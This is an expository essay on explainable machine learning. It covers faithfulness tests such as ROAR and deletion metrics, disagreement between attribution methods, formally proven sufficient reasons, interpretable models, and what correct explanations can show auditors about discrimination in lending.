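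Suppose a lender's data contain both the applicant's postcode and the branch where she applied, and the two nearly always go together. The lender's model uses the postcode and ignores the branch. If a tester deletes the postcode and retrains, the new model will use the branch instead and predict almost as well. The test would make the postcode look unimportant, although the original model depended on it. Hooker and colleagues reply that removing more and more features eventually produces a sharp drop in accuracy, when the last copy of the information disappears. That drop would show that the two features were redundant, but not which one the lender's model had used.

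Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration of ROAR illustrates the problem. They generated data with sixteen features, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, with the twelve useless features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these twelve were removed, which made the bad ranking look good, but with retraining it held up until the informative features began to be removed. They take this as a success for ROAR.

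But their formula adds the same random disturbance, in different proportions, to all sixteen features. A linear model can use the twelve to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four, much as people weigh a cat by holding it on the scales and subtracting their own weight. Their weight is unrelated to the cat's, but the method needs it. The original model very likely used the "useless" features in this way, so the quick fall in accuracy was a true finding about that model. ROAR correctly showed which features are informative about the label, which is a fact about the data.

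ROAR requires retraining the model, and Nauta and colleagues object that retraining does not evaluate correctness with respect to the original model. This matters for compliance, because a regulator wants to know about the model that refused the applicant. Tomsett and colleagues note that ROAR also cannot assess a single explanation, since it gives only one result for a whole method. Outsiders who can only query a model cannot retrain it, so they cannot use ROAR.

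Other remedies keep the original model and try to make the altered inputs more natural. Some researchers fill the deleted areas with output from a generative model, and others use values drawn from real data. Nauta and colleagues warn that even the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes ROAD, a successor to ROAR that avoids retraining. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), however, both tests are persistently biased towards blurry attributions.

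### Tests that contradict each other

Tomsett and colleagues studied how far the tests agree. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and used four attribution methods, including a version of SHAP, to explain its output on all 10,000 test images. They used an edge detector as a control. They scored the maps by single deletion and by incremental deletion from the top and from the bottom of the pixel ranking, replacing each deleted pixel with the average colour or a random one.

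The methods' rankings depended on which pixels were removed first and which colours replaced them. When the most important pixels were removed first, a method that multiplies gradients by the input ranked first with average colours, and SHAP ranked first with random colours. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, while SHAP came third and the gradient method last. The edge detector has no access to the network, yet it outranked methods designed to explain it. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that maps resembling edge detection give low ranks to large patches of uniform colour, and greying these out removes little information.

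Scores for individual images were no more consistent. The correlation between single deletion and incremental deletion from the top ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for plain gradients. Even two runs of the same incremental test, one with average colours and one with random colours, had correlations of only 0.58 to 0.77 across the four methods. Each test also ranked the methods inconsistently from one image to the next. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is chance, the highest value was 0.48, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The method with the best average score may therefore not give the best explanation of a particular case.

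Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset, and they present the results only as proof that such tests can be unreliable. But the conflict isn't limited to images. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features for which any two of three measures (infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency) contradict each other about some pair of explanations. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the contradictions don't require odd behaviour. Shanklin and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Barr and colleagues on disagreement among faithfulness measures, and quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues that found some measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two tests of language models' explanations disagreed on about 48% of cases in one dataset.

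Much of the conflict disappears once the tester has settled what the explanation claims. Shanklin and colleagues sort eight published measures into three groups.

| Group | Measure | What should happen if the explanation is good |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Explanation infidelity | Attributions predict the change in score for each alteration |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Summed attributions track the falls in score when sets of features are replaced |
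| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Removing the named features lowers the score |
| Dependence | AOPC, top feature first | Removing top-ranked features lowers the score quickly |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Disturbing top-ranked features moves the score up or down |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | The named features alone keep the score high |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | Restoring top-ranked features to a blurred input raises the score quickly |
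| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Disturbing the other features leaves the score unchanged |

An applicant who reads "high debt" as something to fix is relying on the claim that the model's decision depends on debt. If the lender defended its notice with a good insertion score, it would be citing a test of a different claim. The table leaves out the randomisation test and ROAR because both change the model itself.

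Even with the measures grouped, the tester must still decide how to replace deleted features, which made a large difference in Tomsett and colleagues' results. Measures within a group can also give conflicting results. If removing a top-ranked feature makes a refusal more certain, the explanation's comprehensiveness score falls, but its score for the prediction gap on important features rises.

Researchers have not agreed on which measures of explanation quality to use, according to *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), which lists 30 earlier reviews. It reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use automated measures and sorted the measures into 41 groups. These cover seven qualities, so only some of them concern correctness. Some researchers have started to train explanation methods to do well on the tests. Shanklin and colleagues mention DeepFaith, a 2025 framework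 that combines ten measures for this purpose. This training may produce better explanations, but a high score on a measure is weak evidence that a method's explanations are correct if the method was trained to achieve that score.

### When explanation methods disagree

Practitioners more often notice that two methods explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

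All but one of the 25 thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures, the simplest of which is:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

With k = 2, the Shapley values for income, debt and postcode (1, 4 and 2) agree perfectly with a narrow LIME fit (1, 6 and 4), because debt and postcode are the top two features in both. If the reference applicant also lives in a flagged postcode, the Shapley values become 1, 6 and 0. The top two features are then debt and income, and agreement with either of the other lists drops to 1/2.

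Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across different types of model and data. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

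Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The two sets of Shapley values are both correct, because they compare the applicant with different people. Methods can also agree because they share a mistake, such as testing the model on the same unrealistic inputs. Nauta and colleagues therefore count agreement between methods as a sign of Coherence, not Correctness.

### A test on money-laundering alerts

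In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Explainable Anti-Money Laundering*, Pousette and Rosendal (2024) tested explanations of money-laundering alerts. Real transactions are confidential, so they used simulated payments on a Swedish mobile network. They trained a graph neural network, which classifies an account partly by the accounts it exchanges payments with, and explained its output with LIME, SHAP and GraphSVX, a related method for graphs.

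The comparison covered the five to ten most important features in each explanation. For most pairs of methods, sign agreement was about 40% to 50%. Agreement on a feature's exact rank was only about 10% to 20%. An investigator who checked the features in order of importance would often have started with a different feature if they had used a different method.

Pousette and Rosendal's correctness test was inconclusive because they had no suitable list of the truly important features to compare the explanations with. Simulated data did not solve this, because the simulation determines which accounts launder money, but the network may have learned to recognise them by other features.

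They did find that when GraphSVX gave a neighbouring account high importance, that account was more likely to be a launderer too. This gives an investigator a useful lead, but it is weak evidence of correctness because it compares the explanation with the facts about the accounts, not with what made the network raise the alert. If launderers tend to trade with each other, the same pattern could appear even if the network made no use of the neighbour's conduct and flagged the account for the size of its own payments.

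## Explanations that are guaranteed to be true

Pousette and Rosendal's correctness test was inconclusive because they did not know which features their network relied on. One way to avoid this problem is to prove from the model's formula that an explanation is true. Another is to use a model that people can read. Both require access to the model or control over it, so they are available mainly to the organisation that runs it and to auditors who can demand the files.

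### Sufficient reasons

Nobody with high debt and a flagged postcode gets a loan from the invented lender, whatever their income. Researchers call such a set of feature values a sufficient reason, or an abductive explanation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, define it as a minimal set X of features for which this holds:

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

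Here v is the applicant's record, κ is the model and c is its decision about her. "Minimal" means that the guarantee fails if any feature is removed from the set.

The table lists every set of features for the refused applicant. Features in the set are fixed at this applicant's values and the others may take any value, so each row covers all the applicants who share the fixed values.

| Values held fixed | Possible scores | Refusal guaranteed? |
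|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | no |
| Low income | 1, 3, 7 | no |
| High debt | 2, 3, 6, 7 | no |
| Flagged postcode | 0, 1, 6, 7 | no |
| Low income, high debt | 3, 7 | no |
| Low income, flagged postcode | 1, 7 | no |
| High debt, flagged postcode | 6, 7 | yes |
| All three | 7 | yes, but not minimal |

High debt together with the flagged postcode is the only sufficient reason for her refusal. Fixing her score at exactly 7 takes all three features, because without low income she would score 6. So it is true that her low income raised her score, but false that she was refused partly because of it. A lender that gives the largest contributors to a score as its reasons for a refusal can make this mistake even if it calculates every contribution correctly. If the lender also used the score to set interest rates, each point would affect her rate, and an explanation of the rate should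 include income.

The guarantee rules out giving the same explanation for opposite decisions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give the invented example of a bank whose software explains declining Clive's loan by his age range and income range, and explains approving his friend Bessie's by exactly the same ranges. They also cite experiments in which similar situations arose up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and models. Two sufficient reasons for opposite decisions can never fit the same person, because the model would have to give that person both decisions.

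A sufficient reason holds for every applicant it fits, whatever the population of applicants. Like a counterfactual, it can be exactly true without reproducing the whole model, so Rudin's argument against surrogates does not rule it out.

A decision may have several sufficient reasons, which lets the lender choose what to report. An applicant with none of the three risk features has two for her approval, "low debt" and "unflagged postcode". Suppose another lender refuses everyone with high debt and every woman. A woman with high debt then has two sufficient reasons for her refusal, and the lender could truthfully tell her only about the debt. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev therefore distinguish finding one sufficient reason for a declined loan from checking whether gender appears in any of them. The second problem is feasible for decision trees, but for some other kinds of model it is harder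 than the first.

### How software finds and proves them

The standard method starts with all the features and tries to remove them one by one. For the refused applicant, it works like this:

1. Let income vary. The possible scores are 6 and 7, both refusals, so income drops out.
2. Let debt vary too. Someone with low debt in a flagged postcode scores 0 or 1 and gets the loan, so debt stays.
3. Fix debt again and let the postcode vary. Someone with high debt in an unflagged postcode scores 2 or 3 and gets the loan, so the postcode stays.

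With thirty yes/no features, a single step could involve hundreds of millions of inputs. Instead of listing them, software translates the model into logical or arithmetic constraints. It adds the fixed values and the condition that the decision is different, then runs a solver, a program that searches for a solution or proves that none exists. Any solution is a counterexample, so the feature stays in the explanation, but if there is none, the feature can be removed. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the constraints for a random forest describe the paths through its trees and their majority vote. Boosted trees add up scores instead of voting, so the solver has to compare the scores of the different outcomes.

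The same tools can make a counterfactual more useful. An ordinary counterfactual describes one altered applicant, and its result may not hold if anything else about her changes. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, also compute which other features have to stay the same. For the refused applicant, none do, so the explanation becomes "With low debt, you would get the loan whatever your income and postcode." That matters to someone who needs two years to pay off a debt and may change jobs in the meantime.

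All of this requires access to the model's internals. People who have only a file of past decisions can quickly check a proposed reason against it, but Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) show in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* that reasons which pass this check can contradict each other. Suppose the file contains just two people, a refused applicant with all three risk features and an approved one with none. Low income then looks sufficient for refusal and low debt looks sufficient for approval, but an applicant can have both. Amgoud and colleagues prove that no sample-based method can always provide an explanation while also keeping it minimal and avoiding such contradictions.

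### What the proofs cost

The number of questions for the solver grows in proportion to the number of features, but each question can be very hard. Checking a sufficient reason over all possible inputs is co-NP-complete in general, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty depends on the type of model. In their 2022 survey, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev listed fast methods for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and models in which each feature pushes the output in only one direction. Random forests and boosted trees are hard in theory but manageable in practice. They still counted neural networks among the models without an efficient solution.

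Computing guaranteed explanations for boosted trees of moderate size is now routine. Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions on 21 tabular datasets with between 7 and 60 features, using models with 50 shallow trees per class. Finding one sufficient reason took 1.5 seconds on average on a laptop, and less than 0.3 seconds for half the predictions. Each reason guarantees the prediction for every possible value of the remaining features. A lender with a boosted-tree model of this size could therefore compute a proven reason for each refusal.

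For larger neural networks, researchers usually prove a weaker guarantee, which covers only small changes to the other features. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) speed up the search by calculating safe limits on how far the network's output can move. They drop a feature from the explanation only if these limits show that the decision cannot change. The explanation is therefore always sufficient within the chosen range, but may be longer than necessary. They also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) explain networks with up to 17 million parameters.

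| Model | Average time per explanation | Average features in the reason | Other features may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, tabular data | 1.5 seconds | 9 | freely |
| Network for traffic signs (Boumazouza and colleagues) | 7.4 seconds | 322 | slightly |
| Network with 17 million parameters, small photographs (De Palma and colleagues) | 7.1 hours | 731 | slightly |

The last row is based on only three photographs, and the solver ran out of time on so many questions that most of the 731 features may be unnecessary. De Palma and colleagues call such explanations too coarse to be useful. Their alternative separates features for which the solver found a counterexample from those it could not settle, and takes 1.8 hours. Even this network is tiny compared with a modern language model. Some researchers instead compute reasons for a simple surrogate model, but Boumazouza and colleagues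 point out that the guarantee may not hold for the original model.

Restricting the proof to small changes can also change the explanation. Suppose "high debt" means more than €20,000 and the applicant owes €30,000. If the proof lets her debt vary by at most €5,000, it stays high throughout that range, so the flagged postcode alone becomes a sufficient reason. This is true within the range, but it would mislead an applicant who didn't know the range. A lender that publishes such a reason should state the range with it.

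Faster methods without proofs are a poor substitute. Anchors and SIS look for sufficient features by sampling altered inputs. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, checked both methods' explanations on three image datasets and found that at most 25% were sufficient, even for small changes to the image. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the proven explanations took between two minutes and nearly three hours.

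A proof can also start from unrealistic assumptions, because the usual definition treats every combination of feature values as possible. If everyone in a flagged postcode had high debt, "flagged postcode" would be enough to guarantee refusal for every real applicant. The solver would still add "high debt", because it would also consider applicants from a flagged postcode without high debt, who do not exist. Researchers can exclude impossible combinations if they know them, though Marques-Silva and Ignatiev described this work as preliminary. The reasons can also be too long. Even those for boosted trees average nine features, more than most people can easily keep in mind.

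### The logical case against Shapley values

A feature can be defined as relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one sufficient reason for that decision. Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang use this definition to argue that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. This happens in the loan model. When the refused applicant is compared with an applicant who has only a flagged postcode, her Shapley values are 1 for income, 6 for debt and 0 for the postcode. Income ranks above the postcode, although income is irrelevant to her refusal and the postcode is relevant.

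These values divide up her score, not the decision. If we divide up the decision instead, counting refusal as 1 and approval as 0 and using the average over all eight kinds of applicant as the reference, debt and postcode get 3/8 each and income gets 0. That removes the problem here, but not in general. Suppose a lender adds a surcharge to its interest rate. Customers who come through a partner broker pay 1 percentage point. Everyone else pays nothing if they have savings and 4 points if they don't.

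| Came through the broker | Has savings | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 0 |
| no | no | 4 |

A customer with savings who came through the broker pays a surcharge of 1 point. Coming through the broker guarantees this surcharge, so it is the only sufficient reason, and her savings are irrelevant. The average surcharge over the four kinds of customer is 1.5. Learning about the broker first lowers the expected surcharge from 1.5 to 1, and learning about her savings next changes nothing. If we learn about her savings first, the expected surcharge falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and learning about the broker raises it to 1. The Shapley values are the averages of these changes over the two orders, 0 for the broker and −0.5 for savings. Someone who took these values as reasons would conclude that the broker played no part.

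Defenders of Shapley values can answer that the calculation is correct. The values add up to the difference between 1 and 1.5, and they describe average effects across combinations, including ones in which the customer had no broker. They were not meant to show that her savings made a difference in her case. This defence works, but it means that people should not read the largest Shapley value as the main reason for an outcome, as they commonly do.

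Relevance does not show how much a feature matters. For the refused loan applicant, it treats debt and postcode alike, although removing the debt lowers her score by 6 and removing the postcode lowers it by only 4. A feature also counts as relevant if it matters only for some very rare combination of the others. Another reply still uses Shapley's rule, but gives a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. The broker then gets 1 and savings get 0. In the loan model, debt and postcode get 1/2 each and income gets 0. Irrelevant features always get 0 under this method, but the software needs a proof for every set it considers.

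### Models that people can read

Rudin's solution is to use a model that people can read. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful to what the model computes. The lender could replace its scoring formula with the rule "refuse if high debt and flagged postcode" and make exactly the same decisions.

The three rules that she compares with COMPAS predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everybody else. Any defendant can see which rule applied. The rules predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. A readable model can still treat people differently because of their sex, but anyone can see this by reading the rules, without an explanation method.

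A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising the following quantity over all possible rule lists:

share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

The user chooses λ. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS did it in under a minute for the Florida data by proving that it could skip most candidates. According to Rudin, older methods that add conditions one at a time may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate.

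Limited evidence suggests that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm. She criticizes a widely used diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, because it shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain but isn't based on data. She says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

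Much of this is one researcher's experience, and it does not show that simple models are always as accurate as complex ones. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability* (2026) reports substantially higher accuracy for models that allow features to act together than for standard neural additive models, which add up one separately learned curve per feature. One percentage point of accuracy may also matter to a lender with a million applications a year, since it amounts to 10,000 decisions. But nobody has to settle whether simplicity generally reduces accuracy before choosing a model. Rudin proposes requiring organisations to report how accurate a readable alternative would be, which would at least make a lender try one. Her stronger proposal is a legal ban on black boxes where a readable model performs equally well.

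She accepts that readable models cost more to build, because they need analysts who understand the subject, and many organisations have none. Suppliers also have little reason to offer them, because it is hard to charge for each use of a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. She argues that analysts' time still costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting.

### Where reading is not enough

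A readable model can still mislead its readers by including conditions that its decision doesn't need. If the refused applicant's path through the lender's decision tree reads "low income, high debt, flagged postcode", she would probably think that all three mattered. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite experiments on trees built with modern software, in which often more than 80% of the paths contained unnecessary conditions. A solver can remove these conditions quickly, so even a readable model may benefit from formal explanation.

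Explanations read from a model's curves are no more reliable than those read from trees. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), Bassan, Elboher and colleagues studied additive models of two credit datasets. People usually read such a model by plotting each feature's curve. The researchers used 1,000 evenly spaced points per curve to find features that seemed to settle a prediction, then checked the results with a solver. Only 31% of these explanations were sufficient on one dataset and 25% on the other, because sharp peaks between the points could reverse the decision. The explanations proven to be sufficient were short, with about four and six features on average, but each took two to five minutes to find.

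The features may also be opaque. "Refuse if the fraud score is above 600" is easy to read, but it explains little if another company's neural network produces the score. Even "flagged postcode" leaves out who flagged it and why. The problem is most obvious with images. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) notes that explanations in terms of pixels are hard to interpret, so it uses meaningful concepts instead, with help from models that link images to text. The explanation then depends on whether those models recognise the concepts correctly, which a proof about the classifier alone cannot establish.

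Some tasks may have no simple model. Rudin thinks that even image classifiers can include some readable parts without losing accuracy, for example by comparing a new case with known ones. Such a classifier is still much harder to read than a list of three rules. A bank that screens scanned documents or free-text payment messages will probably need a large network, and solvers are slowest and produce the longest explanations for large networks. For a credit decision based on a few dozen columns in a table, a lender can already choose between a readable model and a more complex one with proven explanations.

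## What a correct explanation shows about discrimination

Suppose a lender gives a correct explanation of every refusal. Because the explanations are correct, an auditor looking for discrimination can conclude that the model used a protected characteristic if any of them names one. To conclude that the model used no protected characteristic because none is named, the auditor also needs the explanations to be complete.

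### From the explanation to the model

If an explanation names religion and is correct, the model did use religion. If the explanation is false, the auditor will accuse the lender of using religion when its model does not. Conditional Shapley values can cause this mistake, because they can give credit to a feature that the model does not use.

That alone does not tell the auditor whether the model treated anyone unfairly. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, give the example of college admissions. Students who can pay for coaching and retake a test get higher scores, so the same score can mean different things in different groups. A model that uses group membership may then be fairer than one that ignores it.

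The second conclusion fails much more easily. In the loan example, "high debt" is a true explanation of the refusal, but it omits the flagged postcode. It could also omit religion. If another lender refused only members of a religious minority who had high debt, each of them would have got the loan without the debt, so "high debt" would be a true explanation of every refusal. An auditor who saw only this explanation could not tell either lender from one that refuses everyone with high debt.

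Even a complete explanation of one case reveals little about others. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with high debt and also refuses women with low income. For a woman with high debt and a good income, the debt is the only sufficient reason, and her sex played no part. Only the explanations given to women with low income can reveal the discrimination. If an auditor's sample includes none of these women, every explanation in it can be correct and complete without revealing it.

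Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles that claim explainable AI makes decisions fairer. They sorted the claims into seven types, such as that explanations let people report on a model's fairness, find the sources of unfairness or remove it. They found many of the claims vague or poorly matched to what the methods can do. Some articles treat a low importance score for a sensitive feature as a guarantee that a model gives different groups equal outcomes. Deck and colleagues object that a low score is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes.

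### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than another. A lender can do either without the other.

In the surrogate example, 200 of the 1,000 applicants have high debt, and 150 of those 200 live in flagged postcodes. Suppose half of all applicants belong to a religious minority, each half includes 100 people with high debt, and 100 majority applicants have low income. Of the high-debt applicants, all 100 in the minority live in flagged postcodes, but only 50 in the majority do. The table compares the loan model, in the first row, with three other rules.

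| Who is refused | Minority refused | Majority refused | Can editing religion change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with high debt and a flagged postcode | 20% | 10% | no |
| Anyone with high debt | 20% | 20% | no |
| Minority applicants with high debt | 20% | 0% | yes |
| Minority applicants with high debt, majority applicants with low income | 20% | 20% | yes |

Religion has no importance in the loan model, yet the model refuses minority applicants twice as often. The last rule depends on religion but refuses both groups equally often. Deck and colleagues add that groups can differ in the features a lender has good reason to use. If minority applicants had more debt on average, refusing everyone with high debt would produce unequal refusal rates, and a lender that wanted equal rates would have to take religion into account.

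Correct and complete explanations of the last two rules would reveal the disparate treatment, because they would have to mention religion. For the loan model, they would give "high debt and flagged postcode" as the reason for all 150 refusals. They could not mention religion, because it is not an input to the model. Likewise, if a model never receives a person's race, making its explanations more accurate will not make race appear in them.

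The explanations still point the auditor to the postcodes, but the auditor has to look outside the model to find out who lives there and why the lender flagged those areas.

Equal outcomes can also hide differences in reasoning. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. Both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. A comparison of approval rates would miss this, whereas correct attributions could reveal it. Popoola and Sheppard propose a condition that fair explanations should meet:

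P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b)

Here E(X) is the explanation a person gets, X_rel stands for the features relevant to the task, and a and b are two protected groups. Among people with the same relevant features, both groups should get each explanation equally often.

The loan model meets this condition if postcode counts as relevant, because applicants with the same income, debt and postcode get the same explanation regardless of religion. It fails if only income and debt count, because postcode appears in the explanations of all minority applicants with high debt but only half of the majority applicants with high debt. Someone therefore has to decide which features a lender may use before anyone can apply the formula.

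### Testing for discrimination directly

An auditor who can run the model can detect disparate treatment without an explanation method, by changing one applicant's religion, leaving everything else the same and seeing whether the decision changes. This test would expose the last two rules in the table. To run a similar test on a language model that screens job applicants, auditors can change the name on a CV.

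The test can't be applied to religion in the loan model, which has no religion field to edit. If the model had one but ignored it, editing an applicant's religion wouldn't change the decision, because the applicant would still live in the same flagged postcode. Deck and colleagues also mention a philosophical objection, from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, to imagining a person who differs only in sex. Features that look like effects of a person's sex may be part of what sex means socially, so it may make no sense to hold them fixed while changing sex. This is a serious problem for claims about what would have happened to a real woman if she had been a man, but less of a problem for the narrower claim that a model's output depends on a particular field.

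Comparing outcomes by group detects what the first test misses. The auditor needs the lender's decisions and each applicant's group, but not access to the model. In the loan example, refusal rates of 20% and 10% reveal the disparate impact. They also show that "high debt" cannot be the whole explanation, since both groups have the same number of people with high debt.

A gap in refusal rates calls for further inquiry, because the rule behind it may be justified. Even a correct explanation doesn't show whether people in the flagged postcodes repay their loans less often. The auditor also has to choose a measure of fairness, since a lender can satisfy demographic parity but fail equality of opportunity, or the reverse. Demographic parity compares the rates for everyone in each group, while equality of opportunity compares only those who deserve the favourable outcome, such as applicants who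 would have repaid.

Deck and colleagues report that some researchers think fairness audits don't need explanations. Those researchers are largely right about detecting disparate impact, but once an audit finds a gap, somebody has to find out what causes it. In the loan example, setting every postcode to unflagged would remove all 150 refusals, so the gap depends entirely on that feature.

Removing the protected characteristic from a model often leaves its proxies in place. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used the other features in four datasets to identify members of minority groups, and did better than chance on all four. Some developers still drop a sensitive feature when an explanation shows that their model relies on it. Suppose the lender that refuses minority applicants with high debt dropped religion, and its retrained model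 used postcodes instead. If the retrained model made the same decisions as the loan model, the explanations would no longer mention religion, but the gap in refusal rates would only fall from 20 points to 10.

Dropping the feature can also make a model worse for the people this was meant to protect. Deck and colleagues point out that the language of hate speech varies with its target. A detector that ignores the target may therefore mostly learn the patterns for the largest group.

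### Explanations that are less correct for some groups

Even an explanation method that is usually correct may be wrong more often about one group. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) imagine a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the name of the hospital. Its explanations reveal this for men, so doctors overrule the model when they should. For women, the explanations wrongly attribute its diagnoses to fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model and make more mistakes.

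Balagopalan and colleagues measured the fidelity of explanation models separately for each group in data on income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. The groups were men and women in the income and intensive-care data, and racial groups in the other two. The table shows how many percentage points below average the fidelity was for the group with the lowest fidelity when the black box was a neural network. The additive model and the decision tree are global surrogates.

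| Data | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps were large for the law students and mostly small elsewhere. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. If one group was 6.9 points below the average, the other was 13.7 above it, so the group with the worse explanations was about twice as large.

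SHAP had no gap between groups when it used every feature, because its values add up to the model's output for each person by definition. The absence of a gap therefore does not show that the individual attributions were equally correct for every group. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer features, as people often do to make them readable.

They also prove how such errors distort a fairness audit. Let the residual be the surrogate's output minus the model's, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. Then:

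gap in the surrogate's refusal rates − gap in the model's refusal rates = difference between the groups' average residuals

In the loan example, the surrogate "refuse if high debt" refuses 20% of each group. It matches the model on every minority applicant, so their average residual is 0. It wrongly refuses 50 of the 500 majority applicants, so their average residual is 0.1. The surrogate therefore shows no gap between the groups and completely hides the model's real gap of 10 percentage points, which harms the minority, even though its overall fidelity is 95%. An auditor should therefore check fidelity for every group, including those that seem to be at no disadvantage.

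Balagopalan and colleagues reduced the gaps but could not eliminate them. Retraining LIME's local models with extra weight on the cases LIME had got wrong helped on three of the four datasets. Training the decision tree on equal numbers of people from each group mostly did not help. They also simulated an admissions officer who relies on the explanations, and estimated that unequal explanations could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants. This estimate is speculative because its assumptions about human decisions come from studies of a different task.

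Dai and colleagues tested six explanation methods on data about German credit applicants, students and COMPAS defendants. They compared the explanations given for different groups on several qualities, including simplicity and stability, and found significant differences in 30 of 162 tests. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold. Two of the measures assessed whether explanations were true of the model, and 13 of the 54 tests using them found significant differences.

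Dai and colleagues found that SHAP did worse than LIME, with significant differences between groups in 8 of 27 tests, against 3 of 27 for LIME. Balagopalan and colleagues had found the opposite, but they measured fidelity. One of Dai and colleagues' measures adds noise to the features that an explanation ranks low and records how much the output changes. The choice of test can therefore determine which method seems to treat groups more equally.

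### Whether people notice an unfair model

An explanation can expose discrimination only if its readers recognise what it shows. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicts a pass for everyone.

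Eighty-three people judged whether each of eight candidates would pass an exam. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of the university that had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features, and short profiles of similar candidates. Everything on the screen was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. The similar candidates appeared with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model predicts every Black man will fail.

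People who saw the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than those who saw the least. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody in the study worked out the rule.

The experiment shows that true but irrelevant details can make people less suspicious of discrimination, which is a risk for anyone who treats a long explanation as complete. It doesn't show that people overlook discrimination when a correct explanation states it, because the participants had to discover it from only eight cases and the screens never stated the model's reasons.

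A study of parole decisions seems more encouraging. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people to grant or deny parole alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Their accuracy on Black and white candidates differed by an average of 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with both recommendations and charts. The researchers concluded that the charts made people's decisions fairer.

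Daish and colleagues generated the charts with random numbers, so the charts were not true of any model. If they worked, they must have done so by reminding people about bias rather than by being correct.

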